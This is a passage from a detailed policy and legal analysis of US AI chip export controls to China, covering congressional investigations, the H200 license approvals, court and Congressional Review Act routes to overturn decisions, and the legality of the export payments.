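The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026, though the tables are dated May 11. BIS marked the entries "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). More chips evidently shipped after he spoke, because in November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $2.4 billion from H200 and related sales in China. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

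Nvidia said the review took more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Commerce said its January rule imposes significant national security requirements on applicants. A BIS spokesperson added that several agencies take part in decisions and that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. AMD said it complies with export law. Chris McGuire, a former US official, found the share going to listed companies "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done a serious security review. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, drew nearly the opposite conclusion, because officials seemed to have approved only about one chip in four.

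Rasgon's arithmetic is right. Companies had applied to sell 3,444,160 chips, and BIS approved 26 percent of them. But a low approval rate is weak evidence of a strict review, because a company that expects cuts can ask for more than it needs. On December 19, 2025, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, and the tables show approval for 75,000.

The most revealing detail in the release may be that seven of the approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips, which suggests that officials used a standard ceiling for each pairing of buyer and supplier. The H200 rule published in January contains no such ceiling, so outsiders could not have inferred one from it. If there was one, ByteDance and Tencent could each still get 150,000 chips by ordering from both suppliers, with a subsidiary named as the buyer of the AMD chips.

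The committee also said that every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low". Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called fake companies and suspected smuggling fronts. The committee's release called them only "possible" fronts. The *New York Times* had reported that the firms had empty offices and connections to sanctioned companies, and neither firm replied to CNBC. Mast did not establish that BIS had approved sales involving them. Still, the applications show a weakness in the H200 rule, which relies on exporters for much of the information about their own customers.

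The press accounts of the tables don't include the reasons for the decisions or any recommendations from the Defense, State or Energy departments. They also don't show how many of the 2.56 million unapproved chips were due to refusals, reduced quantities or applications still pending. The committee could ask BIS for all of this.

### A yearly report on blacklisted buyers

A request for information helps only if the member of Congress making it knows what to ask for. Congress tried to fix that in August 2025 with the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act, which requires the secretary of commerce to report to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees every year. The reports cover applications to export to companies that are on BIS's Entity List or its list of military end users and that are located or operate in China or another country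 under an American arms embargo.

For each application, the report must give the exporter, item, buyer, estimated value and decision. It must also describe any related inspections and include overall statistics. With several years of reports, a committee could see whether approvals for listed companies were rising and which exporters kept applying.

The first report was due in August 2026. The law keeps the details of individual applications confidential and doesn't require anyone to announce that a report has arrived, so outsiders can't readily tell whether Commerce met the deadline. The chair or ranking member of either committee could tell them without revealing anything about a license.

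Even a complete report would probably have left out most of the H200 approvals. The Pentagon's list of military companies is separate from the Entity List, and Tencent or Alibaba can be on the Pentagon's list without being on the Entity List. The law therefore requires regular reports to Congress on sales to companies that BIS already restricts, but not on large sales to companies that other parts of the government consider dangerous. The tables that Mast released are dated three months before the first report was due, so they probably came from a request.

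### Private interviews and public hearings

Committees also question witnesses, because license files don't record phone calls or motives. In a transcribed interview, a few lawmakers or staff members question a witness behind closed doors, usually with the witness's lawyer present. Witnesses often attend voluntarily. Lying to Congress is a crime both in an interview and at a public hearing, but an interview leaves far more time for follow-up questions.

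The difference was clear when Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. On December 1, 2026, four House lawmakers questioned him for nearly 12 hours. Two days later, he was the only witness at an open Senate Banking Committee hearing on export controls, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. It lasted a little over three hours, and the committee has about two dozen members. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions in the House for nine hours on December 2, Paoletto reported.

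Teter's interview produced the most important new evidence about licensing, including his account of the draft H200 conditions that Kessler sent him. Huang's testimony added less about BIS but gave new details of his contacts with the administration.

Huang testified that he routinely deleted his messages, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He said he couldn't recall whether he had deleted messages with President Trump. A private citizen generally has no duty to keep messages until an investigation or lawsuit is expected, so the habit isn't improper in itself. But it makes the government's copies more important for Congress and for American Oversight's records requests.

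Lawmakers also pressed Huang about Nvidia's $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom project. Representative Gregory Meeks pointed out that a month later, the administration decided to allow H200 sales to China. Huang said the two were unrelated, and the timing alone doesn't show whether they were.

Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence from Nvidia in November, according to Mollman and Feldman. Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials speak to Nvidia's board. In his House interview, Huang said he had told the board that the administration could assure it he had done nothing unlawful and his return posed no security risk. The criminal investigation of Megaspeed was still open. A later inquiry could ask which officials were ready to give that assurance and whether they had consulted the prosecutors.

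Huang also said that the government had never briefed him about its suspicions of Megaspeed's former chief executive. If so, officials may have been protecting an investigation. Huang conceded that she might have had access to devices holding nonpublic information about Nvidia. Senators want a forensic examination of those devices, which Nvidia now has, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

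Huang now told senators that he believed AI chips were being diverted, though in May 2025 he had said publicly that there was no evidence of this. A top House Republican said Huang had "recanted", according to *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026). Huang said the problem lay with companies that buy from Nvidia's customers. He also said Nvidia had developed software to help detect where its chips are and had created new compliance posts.

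By the committees' count, Huang also answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, or about once per page of the 253-page transcript. These counts can mislead, because a lawmaker may ask the same question several times and get the same answer each time. Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, accused Huang of "willful blindness". On December 6, Moolenaar said that Huang "certainly didn't tell us the whole truth", according to ABC News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'certainly didn't tell us the whole truth'* (2026). Nvidia responded that Huang had made clear that the company complies with export law and is committed to working with the government.

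### The subpoena for Lutnick

Officials know more than Huang does about why the government approved a license or moved an investigation, and they have been harder to question. Lutnick was due to testify in public on December 10, but he backed out, then agreed to a closed interview, and finally committed to a public hearing on December 17 (Faisal 2026, *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*). After he withdrew, a Republican senator raised the possibility of a subpoena (Bragg 2026, *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony*).

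On December 3, the Senate Banking Committee authorized a subpoena that lets its chairman, Tim Scott, compel Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify if he doesn't appear. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, proposed it, and it passed by voice vote with no audible objection. CBS News' *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick* (2026) reported that Lutnick was still expected to appear on December 17.

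The threat of a subpoena probably matters more than the subpoena itself. If a cabinet secretary defies one, the Senate can vote to refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges. It has long declined to prosecute officials who withhold information on the president's instructions. A statute also lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, but not against officials who refuse on official grounds. A secretary who skips a hearing called by his own party does damage his political standing, which may be why Lutnick changed his mind.

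Congress can get records more easily from companies than from the executive branch. Nvidia can't claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice and communications confidential, and a court can order it to obey a Senate subpoena. It should have copies of its license applications, the licenses and their conditions, and its emails with Kessler. A committee investigating how officials handled the H200 licenses may therefore get a good part of the answer faster from Nvidia than from Commerce. At the December 3 hearing, Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas to Nvidia's board members to find out what they knew about Huang's conduct and reinstatement. A subpoena for the company's correspondence with BIS would reveal more about export policy.

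### What Senate investigators found in 2024

An earlier inquiry by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had more time. Over 15 months, investigators reviewed thousands of pages from BIS and four chipmakers (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments) whose products kept turning up in Russian weapons. They also questioned officials and independent researchers who traced the parts. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff reported the findings in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine*, published on December 18, 2024.

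They concluded that enforcement was "inadequate at every level" and blamed both Congress and BIS. Adjusted for inflation, the bureau's budget for its main export control work had barely changed since 2010. Its core computer systems dated from 2006. The four companies' exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times as high in 2023 as in 2021, a warning sign because traders there were suspected of sending chips on to Russia. BIS carried out only five inspections in Armenia in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and none in neighboring Georgia.

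Funding was only part of the problem. BIS had never required chipmakers to include particular safeguards in their compliance programs or to submit the programs to outside review. It could fine companies for unknowing violations and fine them more for knowing ones, but the investigators found that it seldom charged "knowing" violations and had not imposed large fines. They recommended stiffer penalties, mandatory safeguards and regular outside reviews. Two years later, Huang told senators about Nvidia's new compliance posts, which the company had chosen to create.

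Some of the subcommittee's numbers came from BIS without an independent check. BIS told the subcommittee it had made 1,304 inspections related to Russian diversion in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The Commerce Department's inspector general later identified 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus for the same two years. The definitions behind the two counts may differ, since the larger one covers suspected transit countries. Unlike the subcommittee, the inspector general's auditors also checked some of the case files.

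The 2024 investigators asked whether BIS had enough staff, modern systems and tough enough penalties. They did not ask whether executives had influenced particular licenses or whether political appointees had interfered in cases. The 2026 committees are asking those questions, but they started only weeks ago, and much of their evidence so far is testimony from one company. A good inquiry would combine the two methods by comparing what witnesses say with a large set of case files.

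### After the change of Congress

*Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026) says Democrats will take control of both chambers within weeks. The change won't affect who can see license files, because ECRA gives the chair and the ranking member the same right to request them. Warren could already request them, and the senior Republicans on the committees will be able to in January.

A new majority would gain the power to publish committee files, schedule hearings and issue subpoenas. A Democratic majority could vote to release material that a Republican one preferred to keep private. Some work may also have to start again, because House subpoenas expire when a Congress ends and the new House must decide whether to re-create the Select Committee on China, which isn't permanent. Transcripts and documents that the committees have already published will remain available to their successors.

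Congressional majorities have sometimes scrutinized export controls under a president of their own party. Democrats wrote the harsh 2024 report on BIS under a Democratic president, and Republicans released the license tables and approved the subpoena for Lutnick under a Republican one. In both cases, though, the majority had reasons to focus on companies or the agency's weaknesses rather than on the president. Democrats will have more reason to ask about Trump's own contacts with Huang, his Nvidia shares and the ballroom donation.

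They will also probably meet more resistance. During Trump's first term, the House subpoenaed Don McGahn, the former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after a long court fight and a change of president. A subpoena issued in January 2027 and contested for as long would produce testimony in early 2029, just after Trump's term ends. If Congress requests the president's personal financial records, it must also show why it needs his records in particular, under a test the Supreme Court set in 2020.

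A Democratic Congress would have faster ways to apply pressure. BIS has asked for hundreds of new positions, and lawmakers could make part of the funding for them depend on BIS regularly providing license data. The Senate must also confirm a permanent inspector general for Commerce and a new head of the Government Accountability Office, so it could insist on nominees who promise to examine chip decisions. The president would have to sign any spending bill, but he also wants the additional staff.

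## Can a court or Congress overturn a decision?

A court can overturn a chip export decision only if the decision violates the Constitution or a clear command in a statute and someone it harmed sues. Congress can cancel most decisions by passing a law, but the president can veto it. Both routes work worst when the government loosens a control, because the companies most directly affected benefit from the change.

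### What judges can still review

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual court test of whether an agency weighed the evidence and explained its decision. The Defense Department has no such exemption for its list of companies linked to China's military. In 2021, a judge suspended its listing of the phone maker Xiaomi because the evidence was too thin, and the department soon dropped the listing. The evidence included Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award its founder had received from the Chinese government. If BIS had put Xiaomi on the Entity List for the same reasons, the judge could not have considered whether they were good enough.

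The exemption doesn't bar constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a man sued after the CIA fired him upon learning that he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't challenge the director's judgment under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but could argue that the firing violated his constitutional rights, because Congress had not clearly barred such claims. *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) applies the same reasoning to ECRA. Such claims help American companies more than Chinese ones, since foreigners without property or a presence in the United States usually can't invoke the Constitution.

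A company can also claim that an official acted beyond their legal powers ("ultra vires"). The leading export control example is *Dart v. United States* (1988), which arose under an older law. An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside an agency, had ruled for an exporter named Dart, and a senior Commerce official reversed the ruling. The law made the official's order final and barred courts from reviewing it, but it allowed the official only to "affirm, modify, or vacate" the judge's decision. The D.C. Circuit held that this didn't include reversing the decision and struck down the order. It reasoned that a ban on review doesn't protect an official who does something the statute plainly doesn't permit.

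Plaintiffs have found it hard to repeat Dart's success. In 2020, BIS put Changji Esquel, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region, on the Entity List over alleged forced labor, which the company denied. The company argued that ECRA did not let BIS list anyone for human rights abuses. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit agreed that it could hear an ultra vires claim under ECRA, but the company had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that was "clear and mandatory". ECRA lets BIS list threats to American foreign policy, and the court thought that foreign policy could reasonably include human rights, so the company lost. FedEx also lost a case in 2022, after arguing that BIS could not punish a carrier for shipments the carrier did not know were illegal.

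The Supreme Court confirmed the strict standard in June 2025 in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, a dispute over a license to store nuclear waste. It added that plaintiffs can't use an ultra vires claim to get around another law's limits on who may sue and how. The justices quoted an earlier comparison of such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football.

A factual mistake is therefore very hard to correct in court. In September 2025, the Chinese chipmaker Yangtze Memory Technologies sued over its place on the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The company said it had searched its records and found "no evidence" of export violations, and that BIS had no basis for thinking it might divert goods to other listed companies. This could be a strong argument in an ordinary APA case if the records supported it, but in an ultra vires case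 the company also has to identify a clear statutory command that BIS disobeyed. A factual mistake about a company doesn't necessarily violate such a command.

Improper influence raises the same difficulty. If a commerce secretary approved a license mainly because a friendly chief executive had called, that might justify an ethics investigation, but a judge could not cancel the license under this standard unless the approval violated a specific prohibition.

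A lawsuit may not reveal much either. In an APA case, the agency normally has to give the judge the records it relied on. But a court can decide an ultra vires case entirely on the wording of a statute, so the government might lose without showing anyone its reasons.

### Who would bring a case

Anyone who sues in federal court needs "standing", meaning a concrete injury that the government caused and that a judge can remedy. A new restriction often gives someone standing. On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued over the directive that had led Anthropic to switch off two AI models. The company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

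Loosening a rule produces far fewer plaintiffs than tightening one. Neither Nvidia nor its Chinese customers had reason to challenge the rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China. The people who objected most strongly were worried about China's military, but courts treat that as a "generalized grievance", a concern shared by the whole public that gives no one in particular the right to sue. Members of Congress usually can't sue merely because they believe an agency has ignored a law they voted for.

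Whether a court reviews a chip decision depends heavily on what BIS decided. BIS has to consider possible lawsuits when it restricts a product, though it will usually win them. It can reasonably expect that nobody will sue when it allows a sale.

### Are the payments legal?

Challenges to the payments tied to chip sales are the most likely to succeed, because both a statute and the Constitution seem to prohibit such payments. ECRA bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state.

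The 15 percent arrangement of August 2025 looks very much like a banned license fee. President Trump said he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something" if he was going to allow the sales (quoted in Dong). The Tax Policy Center said the payment was in effect an export tax, though neither the companies nor the administration used that term. Tom's Hardware reported that the White House was still working out whether and how the deal could be legal days after announcing it. Fortune (2025) reported that the Commerce Department was handling the legal details.

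The Export Clause fits the 15 percent payment less well. Nvidia's H20 chips were made in Taiwan and could go to China without entering the United States, so the government could argue that they were not exported "from any State". Dong acknowledges that some cases support this narrow reading, though the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

The government gave the 25 percent charge on the H200 a more careful legal form. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed it as an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) lays out the arguments on both sides. Defenders can say that the charge is a tariff on imports, so it is neither a license fee nor an export tax. They can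 add that it doesn't apply to chips made in the United States, even those sent to China, that it might apply to some chips that stay in the country, and that it could encourage companies to make more chips in America.

Trump's proclamation makes that defense hard to accept. It exempts chips for American data centers, research, startups, repairs, consumer products and government use, as well as any other use that the commerce secretary thinks will strengthen the American supply chain. The tariff therefore falls almost entirely on chips bound for China, which enter the United States only because BIS requires a laboratory there to test them. The tariff also doesn't seem to reduce imports, which is the purpose of Section 232, and critics could say that the government is bringing in chips so that it can tax them.

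The law requires the Commerce Department to publish the investigation behind a Section 232 tariff but sets no deadline. The report on semiconductors did not appear to be public in March 2026, so outsiders couldn't check whether it covered chips that were only passing through the United States.

Older rulings on the Export Clause favor the critics. In 1915 the Supreme Court struck down a tax on insurance for export shipments because it fell on the process of exporting. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* cites a 1998 ruling on a charge of 0.125 percent of the value of cargo passing through American ports. The government called it a user fee, but the Court found that it was a tax when applied to exports, because the value of cargo is a poor measure of how much a ship uses the port. The H200 charge is also based on value, at 200 times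 that rate. The government would struggle to justify it as a fee for laboratory testing, especially since an independent laboratory does the testing.

The Export Clause is probably the better argument against the 25 percent charge, because a constitutional claim doesn't have to meet the ultra vires standard. Dong is too optimistic in thinking the fee ban is clear enough to meet that standard. The government could argue that Congress meant to ban only charges for handling an application, and that the tariff comes later, when chips enter the country. No court appears to have interpreted the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. A judge who found the government's reading wrong but plausible would probably have to let the charge stand.

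Dong also argues that the payments violate the separation of powers because they are taxes that Congress never authorized. The government would cite *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a president who exceeds his statutory authority doesn't automatically violate the Constitution. If judges accepted that argument, this claim would also face the strict standard.

ECRA's exemption does not protect the tariff, because the tariff was imposed under a different law, Section 232. An importer could challenge it in the Court of International Trade, which hears tariff cases. Judges on that court defer heavily to presidents under Section 232, but they can rule against a president who clearly misreads the law or goes beyond it. Importers sometimes win large cases. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled that the president couldn't impose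 tariffs under an emergency powers law, though it noted that Section 232 authorizes duties.

### Who could challenge the payments

Nvidia has standing to challenge the tariff because it pays it, but winning could end its business in China. The Congressional Research Service points out that if a court struck down the tariff, the government could stop issuing licenses. AMD is in the same position.

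Dong proposes other possible plaintiffs. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei now have to compete with American chips. Cloud companies may lose Chinese customers who can buy chips instead of renting them, and American AI developers face Chinese rivals with better hardware. American chip buyers may wait longer or pay more. Trump suggested that he approved the sales because of the payments, so Dong reasons that the payments caused all these injuries.

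The licenses harm these companies, but the lawsuit would challenge the charge. If a judge canceled the charge and the government kept approving sales, Huawei would face the same competition as before, and Nvidia would have more money to compete with. The plaintiffs would therefore have to convince the judge that the licenses would end along with the charge. The large cloud companies also have a business reason not to sue, since they buy huge numbers of chips from Nvidia.

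States are an interesting alternative because the charge itself hurts them. A state such as California taxes a share of a company's profits:

State tax = state tax rate × company's net income × (sales in the state ÷ all sales)

Nvidia has had to absorb the tariff, which therefore reduces its net income. On the $2.4 billion in quarterly China sales that it reported in November, a 25 percent tariff would come to $600 million. With California's tax rate of 8.84 percent, and assuming that 5 percent of Nvidia's sales were in the state, California would lose about $2.7 million:

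0.0884 × $600 million × 0.05 ≈ $2.7 million

That is a tiny amount for California, but it would be a specific loss of tax revenue, which the Supreme Court has accepted as an injury. The government would reply that Nvidia wouldn't have made these sales without the arrangement, so California gained revenue overall.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service described only one lawsuit related to the payments. Two Nvidia shareholders had sued the company in Delaware in January, claiming that ECRA prohibits such charges. They asked the court only for access to company records, not for an order to stop the payments. Their suit might reveal what Nvidia agreed to, since both the terms and their legality have so far been hard to find out.

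### How Congress can cancel a rule

Congress can reverse a chip decision with an ordinary law, but in the Senate this usually takes 60 votes to end debate. The Congressional Review Act (CRA) of 1996 offers a faster way. Before a new rule takes effect, the agency must send it to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Congress then has about 60 working days to use a faster procedure for canceling the rule. If a Senate committee doesn't act on a resolution to cancel it within 20 days, 30 senators can petition to bring the resolution to the floor, where it needs only a simple majority. The House has no similar shortcut, so its leaders can refuse to hold a vote.

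If the resolution becomes law, the rule has no force, and the agency can't issue another in "substantially the same" form unless Congress authorizes it. Courts have only begun to interpret that phrase. According to Hart-Curran (2026), in *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, the Sixth Circuit compared a new communications rule with the whole of a much broader rule that Congress had canceled, and found in August 2025 that the two were not substantially the same. If other courts agree, BIS could revive part of a canceled rule by issuing that part alone.

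Congress used the Congressional Review Act to overturn one rule before 2017, 16 that year, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. In most of those years, a new president was willing to sign the repeal of the previous president's rules.

Under the CRA, if an agency submits a rule with fewer than 60 working days left in a Congress, the next Congress gets a new chance to cancel it, starting on that Congress's 15th day. The rule on remote access to chips, which BIS published on November 19, 2026, should qualify. The H200 rule was published in January 2026, so if BIS submitted it promptly, the time for a fast-track resolution has almost certainly run out.

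### The press release that was a rule

Agencies sometimes don't submit a policy because they don't consider it a rule. Members of Congress can then ask GAO whether it is one. By custom, a GAO opinion that the policy is a rule takes the place of the missing submission and starts the 60 days.

On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO for such an opinion on the May 2025 press release in which the Commerce Department said it had told staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The department had called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it planned to repeal it. GAO answered in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026).

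Commerce argued that the press release was not a rule because it was not final. Under a test the D.C. Circuit uses, an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. Commerce said that it had only started to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and told the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime. The release was ambiguous about the repeal, since the web version said Commerce had "announced" it and the PDF said "initiated".

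GAO replied that the court's test determines when a private party can sue, not when Congress can review a policy. It still agreed with Commerce that the planned repeal announced in the press release was not ready for review, because Commerce had taken none of the formal steps to repeal the rule. But GAO treated the press release's order not to enforce the rule as final, because Commerce had issued no draft, asked for no comments and described no further stage in which it might reconsider.

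GAO then applied the definition of a rule, which has three main parts:

- An agency must have made the statement. Commerce did, using its own powers under ECRA, so it was not just passing on a decision by the president.
- The statement must apply to the future, and here it also applied to everyone the AI Diffusion Rule covered.
- It must carry out law or policy, or describe how the agency works. Commerce had changed its policy and given its staff new instructions.

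At least two of the Congressional Review Act's three exceptions don't apply to the press release. One is for rules about a particular company or person, but the press release applied to all exporters. Another is for internal matters such as staff leave, which the press release clearly wasn't about.

Commerce had a stronger argument under the exception for internal procedures, which covers rules about how an agency works unless they substantially affect outsiders. It cited earlier decisions in which GAO had applied this exception to enforcement policies. In 2018, for example, GAO found that the Justice Department didn't have to submit its "zero-tolerance" policy on illegal border crossings, because crossing illegally was already a crime and the policy only changed how prosecutors used their time.

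GAO thought the press release was more like one from the credit union regulator, which had ended a requirement to report overdraft fee income. Exporters no longer had to meet the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements to get licenses, file reports and check customers. Commerce had also weakened its own case by telling GAO that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO concluded that no exception applied and that Commerce had to submit the policy to Congress.

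The weakest part of this reasoning is the comparison with student loans. In 2023 the Education Department said that for a year it would not tell credit bureaus about missed payments. GAO decided that this fell under the exception because borrowers still legally owed the money. The AI Diffusion Rule also remained in force, so Commerce could fairly ask why its policy was different. The best answer is that borrowers who stopped paying still owed interest, and the leniency had an end date. Exporters who ignored the AI Diffusion Rule faced no consequences while Commerce's policy lasted, and that policy had no end date.

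### Does the exemption from the APA matter here?

The CRA takes its definition of a rule from section 551 of the APA, and ECRA exempts BIS from that section. BIS could therefore argue that nothing it does under ECRA is a "rule", so Congress can't use the CRA to overturn it.

This argument is probably wrong. ECRA's list of exempted sections, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, stops at 706, and the CRA begins at section 801. The CRA uses section 551's definition to identify which policies agencies must send to Congress, which is different from making BIS follow the APA. GAO applied the definition without discussing the exemption or mentioning any argument by Commerce about it. BIS has also submitted at least one of its export control rules to Congress, which would make little sense if it thought the CRA didn't apply.

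Courts are unlikely to settle whether a decision counts as a rule, because the Congressional Review Act bars them from reviewing what anyone does or fails to do under it. Congress effectively decides that question. In 2025 it canceled three federal approvals of California's vehicle standards, even though the Government Accountability Office had advised that the approvals weren't rules.

### What followed

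Warren had GAO's opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. The next month, the law firm Pillsbury told clients that BIS had not submitted the press release or said whether it would. It warned that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so a later administration could in theory pursue exporters who had relied on the press release. They would have a good defense, since Commerce publicly said it would not enforce the rule.

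No resolution against the press release had become law by November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule as part of its rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept some pieces, including an exception for chip manufacturing. Commerce had told GAO in January that the press release was only the start of a process, but in November BIS wrote that it was formalizing the repeal it had "announced in May 2025". Commerce therefore appears to have made the real decision 18 months earlier, without an official rule or public comments.

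Congress could have canceled BIS's policy of not enforcing the rule by disapproving the press release before the repeal, but it could not have made BIS enforce the rule. Agencies have wide discretion over which cases to pursue, and courts rarely interfere, so BIS could have opened no cases without announcing a policy. Still, cautious companies could no longer have pointed to an official promise, and they might have applied for licenses they didn't strictly expect to need.

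Now that BIS has repealed the rule, such a resolution would matter only for exports made before the repeal. Congress could instead disapprove the November rule, but only in full. That would restore the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce would presumably keep ignoring, and remove the new limits on remote access that many critics of Commerce wanted.

### The suspended affiliates rule

The rule on affiliates of listed companies is a better target for Congress. BIS issued it on September 30, 2025, extending the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. That November, under the truce with China, BIS suspended the rule for a year and published the suspension as a rule.

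On March 5, 2026, Warren and other senators introduced a resolution to cancel the suspension of the affiliates rule, according to the U.S. Senate's *S. J. Res. 112* (2026). If the resolution became law, the rule would take effect again. The Senate Banking Committee did not approve the resolution, but senators used a petition to move it to the full Senate on April 30. As of June, it had not received a recorded vote, according to wtfvote.us' *A joint resolution providing for congressional disapproval* (2026).

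The suspension named in the resolution has since run out. On November 9, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS cited its legal authority but did not explain why it extended the suspension or why it chose two months. It said it had not considered the public comments on the affiliates rule and would do so in a later rulemaking. It also classed the extension as "not significant", so the White House budget office did not have to review it or log meetings with companies about it.

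Senators who want to cancel the extension would probably need a new resolution. The next Congress should get a new 60-day period for one, but the extension will end on January 10, before that period begins. BIS could then issue another extension. By keeping extensions short, BIS can keep changing the rule that Congress has to vote on.

### What the CRA can't reach, and the veto

Several of the most important chip decisions fall outside the CRA altogether.

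| Decision | Can Congress use the CRA? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | Probably not | BIS addressed it to a particular company |
| Individual licenses for China and the Gulf | No | Each concerns a particular sale |
| 25 percent tariff, January 2026 | No | The president imposed it himself, and the CRA covers only agencies |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Yes, but probably too late | It applies to all exporters |
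| Policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Yes, according to GAO | It applied to all exporters |
| Suspension of the affiliates rule | Yes | BIS submitted it as a rule |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Yes | It applies to all exporters |

Even when the CRA covers a decision, Congress needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, so it can't avoid this requirement. A president will rarely sign a measure canceling a policy that his own administration has just adopted. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

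Recent Senate votes against administration rules have fallen well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. On March 25, 2026, senators voted 53–47 against taking up a resolution to cancel a tax rule on wind and solar projects, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). On May 13, a Senate resolution against the withdrawal of a consumer protection rule for military families failed 52–48. Opponents of the administration's rules did better in December 2025, when the Senate agreed, with 50 votes in favor, to take up a resolution against a health department policy on public comments, according to *Motion to Proceed to S.J.Res. 82* (2025). Chip exports to China divide Republicans more than most subjects do, so a resolution on them might get more votes. But it would need about 17 more than the December resolution received to survive a veto.

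From January 2027, the new Democratic majorities will be able to pass resolutions objecting to chip export decisions, though Trump would veto them. The votes would at least make every member take a public position on a particular decision. Some members would rather require congressional approval before certain sales go ahead, so that a president could no longer push a sale through by vetoing Congress's objection.

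The CRA could become more useful after Trump leaves office. The 60 days don't begin until an agency submits a rule or GAO says that it should have, so if BIS doesn't submit a policy, it avoids an early vote but leaves the policy open to cancellation for years. In 2025 Congress used GAO opinions to cancel four Biden-era federal land plans that the Interior Department had never submitted. A future Congress could do the same to any general BIS policy that was never submitted and is still in effect, and a new president might be willing to sign the resolution.

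## What are the reasons for keeping deliberation private?

Courts and Congress can rarely overturn a chip decision, so public criticism is often the main check on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Critics need to know officials' reasons for a decision. The government has six main arguments for keeping those reasons private, and each has some merit.

### Buyers could stockpile

If BIS proposed a chip rule and took comments for 60 days, Chinese companies would have that time to buy the chips BIS wanted to keep from them. Data-center chips stay useful for years, so a rush of orders could undo much of the rule's effect. GAO reported that BIS gave this reason, along with other security and foreign policy concerns, for enforcing its 2022 and 2023 chip rules before the comment periods ended.

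Trade data show that buyers rush to buy before announced controls begin. In October 2023, after the Netherlands had announced limits on chipmaking equipment that would start in January 2024, China's imports from the Netherlands were 29.5 percent higher than a year earlier, though its trade with the European Union as a whole had fallen (South China Morning Post, *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*). China's imports of chipmaking equipment from all countries rose nearly 80 percent that month, to $4.3 billion, Cao reported in the same newspaper. The evidence from Japan is weaker, because Chinese purchases of Japanese equipment jumped 41.6 percent from May to June 2023, just before Japan's controls began, but were still 10.5 percent lower than a year earlier (South China Morning Post, *Chinese chip equipment imports from Japan saw a spike in June*).

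For AI chips, the closest test is the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 and planned to apply from May 15. In the first four months of that year, Malaysia imported $6.45 billion worth of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. Its monthly average was about four times that of 2024, based on Taiwanese government data cited in TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Some of the chips may have been for Malaysia's own data centers. A surge can also come from buyers trying to get around controls already in force. Tom's Hardware noted that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia soared in December 2023, shortly after a US rule.

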